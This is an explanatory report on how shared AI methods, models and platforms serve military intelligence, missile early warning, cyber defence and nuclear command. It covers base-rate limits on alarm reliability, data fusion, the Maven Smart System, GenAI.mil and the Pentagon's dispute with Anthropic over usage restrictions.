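# AI as a Shared Enabling Technology in Intelligence, Surveillance, Cyber Defence and Nuclear Command

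## What is an enabling technology, and which military systems does AI enable?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computing techniques that let machines do work that once needed human thought, such as recognising an object in a photograph, translating a text or planning a series of steps. Specialists call it an enabling technology, meaning one that improves many other systems and is not itself a weapon, because very different military jobs rely on overlapping methods and sometimes overlapping software. Intelligence analysts use AI to sort satellite images, network defenders use it to look for intruders, and the commands in charge of nuclear weapons want it for warning, planning and communications. The stakes vary widely. An analyst who mislabels a truck can often correct the mistake the next day, but a false report of a missile attack could leave a head of government with minutes to respond.

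### An enabler rather than a weapon

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) sorted technologies by their basic use. The telegraph connects people in different places, a railway carries them, and a munition damages a target. Electricity has no single purpose and improves devices of every kind, so it fits none of these categories. Horowitz grouped AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine. A report he co-wrote two months later for CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, contrasted AI with a nuclear device and a battleship.

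According to Horowitz, AI can steer machines such as drones without a human operator, and it can interpret information. Several AI systems together can also support command by analysing large sets of data and making forecasts. Image recognition algorithms rapidly identify and label what is in an image, for both civilian and military users. The same operation is used to tag holiday photographs or products in a shop and, in Project Maven, a US military programme, to analyse drone video.

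The label "enabling technology" describes what kind of thing AI is, but doesn't indicate how dangerous it is. A missile with AI in its guidance system is still a munition, and the AI may make it a better one. The distinction between an enabling technology and a weapon matters more for measurement. Analysts can count missiles and estimate their range, but AI is not "a definite, unified or even verifiable technology", as Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) put it in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

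Using an enabling technology well also matters more than owning it. Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it as a way to supply battleships with spotter planes. The Japanese and US navies used it as a mobile airfield and changed naval warfare. Horowitz expected military AI to spread quickly, and early leads to shrink, if commercial firms led its development. If the important uses needed military research or very costly computing, he expected the richest states to keep their advantage.

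Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task. General-purpose models have since strengthened the comparison with electricity, because one trained model can now handle many tasks. Adapting one to a specialised field takes far less data than the original training, according to a SIPRI background paper (2024). The original training still requires large amounts of computing power, so the second of Horowitz's possibilities remains possible.

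### Four functions: ISR, early warning, cyber defence and NC3

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) means collecting and interpreting information about an adversary. It uses satellite photographs, drone video, radar returns, intercepted signals and public documents to identify objects, track movements and eventually judge what the adversary is doing. Commanders and political leaders use that judgement. The main difficulty is the volume of data. Computer Weekly's *AI to advance Swedish military systems* describes surveillance drones that send a continuous stream of data to an analysis centre. Machine learning, in which software derives statistical patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, suits this volume of data.

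Early warning is narrower and much faster. It consists of the satellites, radars and software that detect and assess a possible missile attack. In the United States, infrared satellites pick up the heat of a launch and ground radars track what follows. A few senior officers and the President then receive an assessment of whether an attack is in progress. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that some of these radars also serve missile defence.

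Cyber defence means finding and fixing weaknesses in computer systems, and detecting and stopping intruders. It uses data from network traffic, files and program code. In one common method, software learns what normal activity looks like on a network and flags departures from it. Security staff receive alerts and lists of flaws to repair, and some systems block attacks automatically. Every function described here runs on computers and so needs this protection. US law requires a yearly assessment of how well nuclear command systems would withstand a cyberattack.

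An alert can show that someone has broken in without showing why. In the foreword to *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*, a joint US–Chinese study by Levite, Lyu and colleagues (2021), Thomas Carothers writes that an intruder in a strategic network may only want warning of a future attack, or may be preparing to disable the system, and that officials who find the traces may well assume the worst.

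NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications: the systems through which leaders are warned, decide, and send orders to nuclear forces. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* lists five functions:

- situation monitoring, which other writers call situational awareness
- planning
- decision-making
- force direction, which means sending the President's orders to the forces
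- force management, which means looking after weapons and units spread over a wide area

NC3 includes people and procedures as well as hardware. A Congressional Research Service primer cites an estimate that the hardware comprises 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, while *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) gives "more than 200", citing an earlier edition of the primer. Neither figure is an official count. The Congressional Budget Office expects the United States to spend $154 billion on running and modernising NC3 from 2025 through 2034.

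Saltini and colleagues quote a US audit finding that most of these systems support conventional as well as nuclear missions. One family of hardened satellites, for example, carries messages for both nuclear and conventional forces. Specialists call this sharing entanglement. An attack on one of these satellites during a conventional war would also damage the nuclear command system, whatever the attacker intended.

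The definition of NC3 varies by writer and country. American specialists in the 1980s often wrote NC3I, with an I for intelligence. The two terms meant much the same thing, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) in Asia Pacific*, because the communications network also carried the sensor data that commanders needed. Chinese military writers more often use "strategic command and control". Kania (2020) notes in *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges* that this term also covers non-nuclear systems. American statements about "NC3" and Chinese statements about "strategic command" may therefore refer to different equipment.

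China also publishes much less about its arrangements. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) relies largely on secondary sources. One of them concludes that nuclear orders would most likely pass directly from the Central Military Commission, the top military body, to the launch units.

### From a sensor to a president

The US warning chain connects these functions. When a ballistic missile leaves its silo, an infrared satellite detects the heat and transmits the data to the ground, where software checks it for signs of a launch. The US Department of Defense calls this step surveillance. In the next step, correlation, computers and analysts compare the satellite data with other sensor reports and intelligence. ISR helps them distinguish an attack from a sensor fault, because an attack is more plausible if the adversary has been moving its forces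 than if the week has been uneventful.

The next step is warning, in which staff check the automated displays by voice with the sensor sites. Saltini and colleagues report that an alert requires detection by at least two independent kinds of sensor. Infrared and radar rely on different physics, so a flaw that causes an error in one should not affect the other. The last step is assessment, in which the commander of NORAD (the joint US–Canadian air defence command) uses the sensor data to judge how likely it is that North America is under attack.

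Decision-support software summarises a situation, proposes options or predicts their effects for a human who decides. In nuclear command, it works out where each missile is heading and how long it will take to arrive. The President, the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff receive this assessment on an emergency conference call.

Only the President can authorise a nuclear strike. An order would travel by cable, radio, aircraft and satellite to missile crews, bombers and submarines. Submarines are the hardest to reach, because seawater blocks most radio waves. The Navy broadcasts to them from about ten very-low-frequency transmitters around the world and keeps relay aircraft in case an attack destroys the ground stations.

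Cyber defence has to protect every step in this sequence, so it is not a separate step. If an intruder inserted a false radar track into the network, it could reach the conference call looking just like a real track.

### Deterrence, and the first wave of automation

This apparatus is meant to persuade an adversary that a nuclear attack would bring a nuclear reply. That depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Counterforce strikes threaten this capability because they target a state's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities.

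Strategic stability means that no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first or to build up its nuclear forces. Boulanin and colleagues call the first condition crisis stability and the second arms race stability. Both depend as much on what states believe about their rivals' capabilities as on the capabilities themselves. For example, a state that only suspects a rival is learning to find its hidden missiles has a reason to build more missiles.

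During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both adopted launch on warning, a posture that allows a country to launch its missiles after it detects an attack and before the attack lands. This protects the missiles from being destroyed in their silos but leaves leaders very little time to decide. Partly for that reason, both countries began turning to automation in the 1960s. Processing radar data faster could give leaders more of that time, and automated systems also helped target missiles and transmit launch orders.

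These early systems used rule-based AI, in which programmers write out every instruction. Engineers could predict what the software would do, but the crude sensors and computers feeding it produced false alarms. Policymakers on both sides therefore refused to delegate the higher judgements and kept a human in the loop, meaning that a system cannot complete an action unless a person approves it. Official US policy still uses the phrase, though governments and scholars disagree about how much control it guarantees.

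The Soviet Union went furthest toward automating retaliation. In 1985 it deployed Perimetr, which Western writers call the Dead Hand. The system checked whether someone had switched it on, whether a nuclear weapon had struck Soviet soil, and whether the link to the General Staff's war room had failed. If all three were true, authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker, so by this account a person still took the last step.

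### Where AI could enter nuclear deterrence

Boulanin and colleagues mapped where newer forms of AI could enter this structure. They looked at machine learning and at autonomy, the ability of a machine to carry out tasks without human input.

| Area | Uses that Boulanin and colleagues foresaw |
|---|---|
| Early warning and ISR | Better detection by sensors; searching and combining intelligence data; predicting an adversary's nuclear activity; long patrols by uncrewed craft |
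| Command and control | Protection against cyberattack and jamming; managing forces and stockpiles; back-up communications by long-endurance drones |
| Delivery systems | More precise navigation for missiles; control of hypersonic vehicles; uncrewed aircraft and submarines |
| Non-nuclear operations | Air, missile and space defence; cyber security and cyberattack; electronic and information warfare; conventional precision strikes; physical protection of nuclear sites |

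The map shows possible military uses of AI. Secrecy makes it hard to say how many of them any state has adopted, and the 2020 study warned that governments may exaggerate or play down what they disclose.

Boulanin and colleagues saw "major promise" for AI in early warning and in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, which largely involve finding patterns in data. They expected little near-term change in command and control because much of it was already automated, ordinary rule-based software could automate more, and machine learning was too unpredictable for a system in which engineers must understand every result. Most nuclear experts agreed, although in 2019 two Americans publicly called for a fully automated command system based on machine learning.

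Machine learning has entered official plans for command and control sooner than the 2020 study suggested, but stated US policy is still against letting it decide on a launch. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, described AI as "central" to modernising NC3. Cotton envisaged using it to process data, share information and support decisions, with humans keeping the final judgement on nuclear use.

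Delivery systems gain more from removing the crew than from machine intelligence. A ballistic missile already steers itself once launched. An uncrewed aircraft or submarine can stay out far longer than a crewed one, and commanders can call it back. Machine intelligence matters more in deep water, where operators cannot steer a vehicle by remote control. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a reported range of 10,000 kilometres, therefore has to operate autonomously.

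Non-nuclear operations are the broadest area of military AI use and the easiest to overlook. Air defences have used software to recognise and rank targets since the 1970s, and Russia has placed guard robots with the convoys of its mobile Yars nuclear missiles. Air defences could stop an incoming nuclear weapon and the robots protect Russia's means of retaliation, though neither system launches nuclear weapons itself.

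Chinese analysts focus on similar areas. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) reports three concerns in their writing: AI inside NC3, AI that makes weapons more autonomous, and AI in conventional systems that share platforms with nuclear command. In the last case, a state could change its nuclear command system without deciding to put AI into it, by upgrading the conventional equipment they share.

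## How can one AI capability serve surveillance, cyber defence and command at once?

AI can serve several military functions through shared equipment, but two systems can also use the same mathematics without sharing any hardware, software or data. "The same AI" can therefore describe very different degrees of sharing, and a claim about one degree may not hold for another.

### Four meanings of "the same AI"

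In the loosest sense, two systems share an AI capability when they use the same method. Network defenders, for example, look for intruders with anomaly detection, which flags departures from normal. Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009) surveyed the field in *Anomaly Detection*, hoping to show how techniques from one area could work in others for which they were not intended. The uses they list include detecting credit card fraud, network intrusion, faults in safety-critical systems and enemy military activity. A bank and an air force that both use anomaly detection share only the method, so nothing that happens in the bank's computers affects the air force.

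Users are more closely tied when they share a trained model. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and two users have the same model if they run the same parameters. Such sharing was rare while most AI was narrow. Mishra and Reiner (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that a narrow model cannot transfer what it has learned from one domain to another. It also often needs retraining when its task or surroundings change. For example, a network trained to find missile launchers in photographs is useless for reading computer logs. Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text, can do many jobs with one set of parameters.

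Several models can run on one software platform, the set of programs that collects, processes and displays data. The US Space Force is building such a platform, called FORGE, for its missile-warning satellites. Space Operations Command, which runs the satellites, announced that a warning squadron in Colorado had accepted a new instalment of the software in September 2025. The command's officers describe FORGE as a platform for missile warning, battlespace awareness (following military activity in a region) and technical intelligence (studying foreign weapons), and the new instalment has cyber defence built in. Shephard Media's *Raytheon missile warning data processing system declared operational* adds that the data-processing part of FORGE also handles data from civil and environmental sensors. In its announcement, the Space Force describes the software as more automated and does not call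 it AI, but a model installed on a platform like this could serve all of those users.

Separate systems can also depend on the same data. According to the U.S. Space Force fact sheet *Space Based Infrared System*, the infrared sensors on the current warning satellites support missile warning, missile defence, battlespace awareness and technical intelligence. One sensor scans the Earth continuously for launches, and a second, steerable one revisits regions of interest. The satellites send both raw data and processed detections to the ground, so different programs can analyse the same scene for different purposes.

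These distinctions affect how widely a fault can spread. A flaw in a shared model or sensor can reach every user at once, while teams that share only a method would all have the same fault only if each made the same mistake separately.

### Finding rare patterns

Launch detection, image search and network defence all involve looking for a few important items among many harmless ones. In each case, the software divides the data into items, scores each one and passes on those that score above a threshold.

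In launch detection, an item is a patch of the infrared view over a short interval, and the score reflects how closely a bright spot resembles a rocket in heat and movement. In image search, the software cuts a satellite photograph into small tiles, and a neural network scores each tile for its resemblance to an object such as a missile launcher. On a computer network, the items are logins, commands and connections.

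*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) compares two strategies for producing the score. Signature detection compares each item with known examples of an attack, so it is good at catching familiar attacks and poor at catching new ones. Anomaly detection can catch a new attack, but an intruder who changes habits slowly may train the system to treat the intrusion as normal. Missile warning has relied on written rules, which suit this task because engineers know what a launch looks like. Network defenders need both strategies because attackers keep inventing new methods.

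Kurtenbach, Manly and Metzinger (2025), in *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity*, applied the anomaly method to strategic warning by examining whether Russian satellites had behaved unusually before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. For each of 2,544 objects, they trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input, in this case six numbers describing an orbit, and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal orbits reconstructs them well, so a large error suggests that something has changed. The share of observations flagged as anomalous rose from 0.19% in one six-month period to 3.01% in the six months before the invasion.

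The design of the test weakens what looks like a strong warning signal. The training data ran up to 23 August 2021 and included the entire quiet period used for comparison. The lead-up period began the next day. Models usually make smaller errors on data they were trained on, so at least part of the jump could have appeared without any war. The anomaly rate then climbed to 27.83% over the two years after the invasion. Kurtenbach and colleagues see this as a sign of growing military activity in space, but the rate would also rise as the training data became outdated. One striking cluster of anomalies came mainly from a small educational satellite built by a university in Samara.

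### How far to trust an alarm

Any such detector gives each item a score, *s*, and raises an alarm when *s* is at or above a threshold, *t*. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of real events that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of harmless items that do. Lowering *t* catches more real events but also causes more false alarms, so improving *d* usually makes *f* worse.

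Neither rate gives the chance that a particular alarm is real. That also depends on the base rate, *p*, which is the share of all items that are real events. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines the three:

P(real | alarm) = (*p* × *d*) / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The top line counts the real alarms and the bottom line counts all alarms, real and false. People judging such cases by intuition tend to leave out *p*. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how people rely on AI advice, gives a medical example. A mammogram catches 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, but 1% of the women screened have cancer, so only about 7% of those who test positive once have the disease.

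As a hypothetical example, suppose one detector serves three functions. In each, it catches 99% of real events and raises one false alarm per million checks.

| Use | Checks | Real events | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Early warning, one check a minute | 525,600 a year | 1 in 1,000 chance a year | about 0.53 a year | about 0.2% |
| (b) Network defence | 1 billion a day | 10 a day | about 1,000 a day | about 1% |
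| (c) Image search for launchers | 10,000 tiles | 50 tiles | about 0.01 per search | more than 99.9% |

The detector is equally good in early warning, network defence and image search, but the share of its alerts that are real varies widely. In early warning, it raises a false alarm roughly once every two years, while a real attack comes once in a thousand years on average. In network defence, staff receive about ten real alerts and a thousand false ones a day. In the image search, nearly every alert is real, because one tile in 200 shows a launcher and few tiles could trigger a false alarm.

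A better detection rate would hardly help the first two users. Even if the early-warning detector caught every attack, only about 0.2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson found the same pattern in a small computer network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 records, about 66% of alarms were real. Cutting the detection rate to 70% lowered that only to about 58%. Erbacher (2022) concluded in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the problem remained, and that people in the field still lacked a clear idea of how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be.

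Early warning requires an extremely low false-alarm rate. For even half of its alarms to be real, the detector in the example could raise only about one false alarm per thousand years. Nobody could confirm such a rate from operating experience because, by a standard statistical rule, 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years without a false alarm.

The base rate can also change while the detector stays the same. Suppose a crisis raises the chance of an attack in a given month to one in ten. The chance of a false alarm that month is still about 4%, but an alarm would now be real about 69% of the time. Someone has to judge how likely an attack is before the alarm sounds, and that judgement depends largely on intelligence.

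People made this judgement in October 1960. *Man and Machine* (2013), a paper on risk and trust in AI, recounts how a US radar system reported missile launches from Siberia, at an alarm level that meant a 99.9% likelihood of attack. The Soviet leader was in New York at the time, which made an attack very unlikely, and the alarm was false. A fixed figure of 99.9% could have been right only for one base rate of attack, and the leader's visit had lowered the base rate.

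Image search can also be harder than in the example. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, searched about 90,000 square kilometres of south-east China for air-defence missile sites. Their detector was more than 99% accurate in tests. It scored 19.7 million overlapping pieces of imagery, and the software grouped the high scores into 354 candidate sites. These included all 16 known sites, but the other 338 were false, so only 4.5% of the candidates were real. The list was still useful because analysts can check 354 places far more quickly than a whole region. In an earlier study of the same area, reviewing some 2,100 candidates took about 42 minutes, 81 times faster than an unaided visual search.

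### Combining sources

Checking a doubtful alarm against another source can make it more trustworthy. Cannaday and colleagues trained additional detectors to find the parts of a missile site, such as launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles. A real site should contain several of these close together. Combining the results cut the list from 354 candidates to 26, of which 15 were real. A more cautious setting kept all 16 real sites but also 39 false ones.

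Each independent source that raises an alarm multiplies the odds of a real event by *d*/*f*, which is 990,000 for the detector in the example. Before any alarm, the odds of an attack in a given minute are about 1 to 526 million. An infrared alarm brings them to about 1 to 530. If a radar of equal quality also raises an alarm, they become about 1,900 to 1 in favour. This explains why the US warning system requires detections from two kinds of sensor.

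The calculation assumes that infrared and radar false alarms are independent. If one in a hundred infrared false alarms also appeared on the radar, two matching alarms would indicate a real attack only about 16% of the time.

Combining sources, which engineers call data fusion, follows a similar sequence in every function. The software puts the reports into a common format, works out which concern the same thing, weighs each by its reliability and produces a single estimate. In missile tracking, the estimate is a position, a speed and a likely point of impact. The laws of motion help narrow the estimate, because a warhead can't jump from one place to another between radar readings.

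Attributing a cyberattack means finding out who carried it out. The evidence might include code similar to that used in earlier attacks, the servers the intruders used and intercepted messages. Fusion software can weigh these clues and rank the suspects. But an intruder can copy another group's code or route an attack through another country. Several clues that seem independent may then come from one deception, which the software can't detect by checking them against the laws of physics.

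A commander's picture of the situation combines the most sources: tracks of aircraft and missiles, the positions of friendly forces, intelligence reports and the state of communications. Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, a NORAD system that fuses data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. The data used to stay in separate systems, so NORAD could not see the whole picture.

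The Pentagon's plan for linking all its forces, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, extends this approach. Its three stages are "sense", "make sense" and "act". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes AI as central to "make sense", the stage where software takes in and organises information for commanders. One of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). This shows an intention to connect NC3 to the wider system, but it doesn't show that AI already handles nuclear warning data.

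### One language model, three jobs

A language model can often switch tasks when a user changes the instructions, whereas a detector needs new training for each kind of data. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, which includes both the instructions and the documents, so new instructions can change its output while its parameters stay the same.

An intelligence analyst can give a language model a stack of reports and ask for a summary. A programmer working on cyber defence can give it code and ask for weaknesses, which it can identify because its training text included a great deal of code. In command, a staff officer can describe the situation, the available forces and the goal, and ask for possible courses of action. Saltini (2025) says in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* that language models have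 an exceptional ability to generalise across tasks like these.

By 2024 armed forces were trying language models for all three purposes. SIPRI reported that branches of the US military were testing their own models to summarise and classify text, that Britain's defence ministry was investigating language models for cyber defence, and that China was reportedly using Baidu's Ernie Bot to improve combat simulations and support decisions. None of these was fully operational at the time.

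Language models also help to build weapons. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* describes how the company uses them on the flight software of the Next Generation Interceptor, a US missile meant to destroy incoming warheads. The models flag places where parts of a program running at the same time might interfere with one another.

The three jobs differ in how easily people can check the results. Programmers can run the corrected code and see whether it works. An analyst can compare a summary with the original reports, though this uses up some of the time saved. A commander can't test an option for a nuclear crisis before choosing it. Language models also sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which is known as hallucination, and a commander under time pressure has few ways to spot these errors.

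The detector equation doesn't fit this kind of output well, because a summary can omit a fact, invent one or give one the wrong emphasis, and no single false-alarm rate covers all three errors. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, gives the hypothetical example of a leader asking an AI system whether there is evidence that an enemy nuclear attack is "likely". The system might treat "likely" as a probability above 50% and answer yes. The leader might take the word to mean a higher probability, and so believe the danger is greater than the system estimated.

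### What carries over from one function to another

The method carries over most easily, along with much of the code. To detect missile sites, Cannaday and colleagues took an existing neural network, already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on 101 Chinese sites outside the search area. A network that has learned to recognise edges, shapes and textures in ordinary photographs can also recognise them in satellite images. Staff can move too, since an engineer who can train a detector and set its threshold can do so for network logs or infrared data. Reusing methods, code and staff reduces the work of extending AI from one military function to the next.

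The base rate does not carry over between uses. A team that moved the image-search detector to early warning would go from alarms that are almost always real to alarms that are almost always false. The staff's habits could be as much of a problem as the software. Image analysts who have learned to trust every alert would be too ready to believe a warning of attack, while network defenders might be too ready to dismiss one. Axelsson cites studies of power stations and other industrial plants suggesting that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

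Each function also needs its own training data. Military photographs are harder to obtain than ordinary ones, and normal traffic on one network may look suspicious on another. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how armed forces should judge AI's readiness, warns that a system can perform well in development and then encounter entirely new patterns in a real conflict.

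These uses differ most in how much harm an error does. A user should act on an alarm when the chance that it is real, multiplied by the harm of ignoring a real event, exceeds the chance that it is false, multiplied by the harm of acting on a false one. In network defence, a false alert usually takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for intruders who misuse a computer's own built-in tools. Because real attacks are rare, the detector produced far more false alarms than its developers expected. They still advised against reducing false alarms too far, since analysts could sort through them but could not catch an attack that the software had missed.

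That advice would be dangerous in early warning if an alarm led directly to a response. Ignoring a real attack and answering an imaginary one could both be catastrophic, and no threshold removes both risks. The US system separates the alarm from the decision by having people carry out a series of checks after an alert. An alarm that is real 0.2% of the time can justify a phone call, but not a launch.

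### The shortage of data on nuclear crises

States test missiles and launch satellites, so sensors have many real launches to observe. But no sensor has recorded a large nuclear attack, and the crises that came close to one are few and unlike each other. The data for recognising a launch are therefore much better than the data for judging what it means.

McDonnell and colleagues argue that military AI will learn mostly from peacetime competition, because crises and wars are rare, although commanders will expect it to work in all three. The same act can mean different things in each. In peacetime, a massive cyberattack might look like grounds for a nuclear response. In a war that had already killed thousands, an adversary that chose a cyberattack over a missile strike could be moving towards restraint. A model trained on peacetime data might miss the difference and recommend escalation. A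 poorly trained model could also mistake a technical fault for an attack when a headquarters loses contact with several warning sensors.

Secrecy makes the shortage worse. SIPRI notes that states differ greatly in how much information is public about their nuclear forces and command systems, and that even officials with security clearances have limited access to some information. The historical cases also come largely from a contest between two superpowers, while nine states now have nuclear weapons. A language model can be trained on histories of the Cuban missile crisis, but historians wrote them knowing the outcome, which leaders did not know at the time.

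Simulation is the usual way to make up for missing data. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) describes researchers using a driving simulator to produce labelled pictures of objects that are rare in street photographs, such as fire hydrants. Armed forces similarly lack pictures of enemy vehicles. According to *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026), military image collections are often small and sensitive, and earlier studies found clear gains when artificial images supplemented real ones.

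Those gains depend on having some real data for comparison. A simulator always differs from the world in some respects, and a model trained in it can learn those differences as if they were facts. Engineers call this the simulation-to-reality gap. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026), which deals with engineering systems such as radio networks, concludes that only tests on real data can show whether simulated data have helped. It offers a method that needs few such tests, but there are no real data from a nuclear exchange to test against.

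Simulation is therefore more trustworthy for physics than for politics. Engineers can compare a simulated rocket plume with the plume of a test launch. A simulated crisis has to include assumptions about how frightened leaders behave, and a model trained on thousands of these simulations will learn those assumptions. SIPRI describes a related risk in wargames, where an AI system may repeat what is already known and offer no new insight.

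Kurtenbach and colleagues had only one war on which to test their satellite method, and they suggest using military exercises as a substitute. Exercises are frequent and involve real forces, so they would provide much more data. But a warning system most needs to distinguish exercises from preparations for war, and a model that learned to treat them as examples of war would probably raise an alarm at the next one.

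## Where is the same AI already used across these functions?

In the United States, where the public evidence is best, one software platform now serves intelligence analysts, targeting staff and budget officials, and a few companies supply language models for many of the same jobs. Much less is public about nuclear command. US officials have described what they want AI to do there, but outsiders have to infer most of what is already in place.

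### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven, the US programme that applied image recognition to drone video, began in 2017 and led to a much broader product, the Maven Smart System. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), a news report named after the Pentagon's chief AI officer, describes it as a command-and-control system. The software company Palantir brings sensor data and intelligence reports together in one interface, where a user can identify a target, compare ways of responding and follow the outcome.

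Stanley said in September 2026 that Maven was also proving useful for logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budget data, and that it was expanding into modelling and simulation. The war with Iran earlier that year had shown that the Pentagon needed a clearer view of its munitions stocks. Maven has also replaced older data-analysis systems. Stanley put the number at "six, eight, ten", according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

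The number of people using Maven grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by 22 September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Mazol linked the growth to the Iran war. In March, the deputy defence secretary told officials to make Maven a program of record, with a regular place in the defence budget, by the end of September. The Marine Corps widened its access on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The Coast Guard's latest modernisation plan also includes Maven (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

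Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the Iran war, or about 340 a day. That figure doesn't show how many of the targets Maven found, or how many were correctly identified.

These users share a platform but not necessarily an AI model or data. A shortage of secure computing power may lead them to share models too, because adapting one model for several jobs will probably be easier than training several while the shortage lasts. Mazol said that the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, and it has asked Congress to fund government-owned ones.

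### GenAI.mil

Maven is a tool for military operations. The Pentagon's other large AI platform, GenAI.mil, announced in December 2025, offers commercial language models for general office work. The Pentagon hopes to reach more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors with it.

Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI portal. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on 31 August 2026. All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon expects staff to use its version of ChatGPT for documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work gave travel forms as an example. GenAI.mil is therefore not evidence that language models choose targets or inform nuclear decisions.

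Some of the same companies' models do run on classified networks. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees Pentagon research, told reporters in September that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT they had tried and found Grok very fast. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, notes that classified and unclassified systems differ in their suppliers, security levels and methods of deployment. The version of ChatGPT used to fill in a travel form may therefore differ from the one on Maven, even if the two share most of their training.

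In December 2024 the Pentagon announced four pilot projects for advanced AI models. Saalman reports that they covered 15 uses, including command and control, decision support, software development and cyber security. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026).

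Staff who have access to GenAI.mil may still make limited use of it. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid subscription to Claude, Anthropic's model. The official complained that GenAI.mil could not connect to other software or work inside an email inbox.

### One supplier in many functions

The Pentagon had meant to include Claude in GenAI.mil, but a dispute with Anthropic ended that plan. The lawsuits that followed made public an unusual amount of detail about how widely Anthropic's models had spread. Much of it comes from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which lists undisputed facts.

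US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's usage policy let the Pentagon use the models to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human direction. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the models and had no technical means of enforcing them.

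Company statements and news reports describe how Anthropic's models have actually been used. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company had been the first developer of advanced AI to put models on the US government's classified networks and in the National Laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) In a later statement, Anthropic listed operational planning and cyber operations among the uses it had supported. Claude's main military task was to sift and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports, according to a source cited in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Some of that analysis ran through Maven, according to BBC News Mundo's *El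 Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

| Function | What is known about Claude | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | Summarised reports and found patterns in them, partly through Maven | Anthropic's statements; press reports citing unnamed sources |
| Planning and simulation | Supported operational planning and modelling | Anthropic's statements |
| Cyber operations | Supported cyber operations; the usage policy allowed offensive ones | Anthropic's statements; court record |
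| Nuclear weapons work | Ran at the National Laboratories; Anthropic also built a tool with the US nuclear weapons agency | Anthropic's statements; Salem |
| Nuclear command | No confirmed use | A Pentagon memo, discussed below, ordered its removal from nuclear systems |

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet control weapons reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, it argued that AI had made things possible that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than a user intended.

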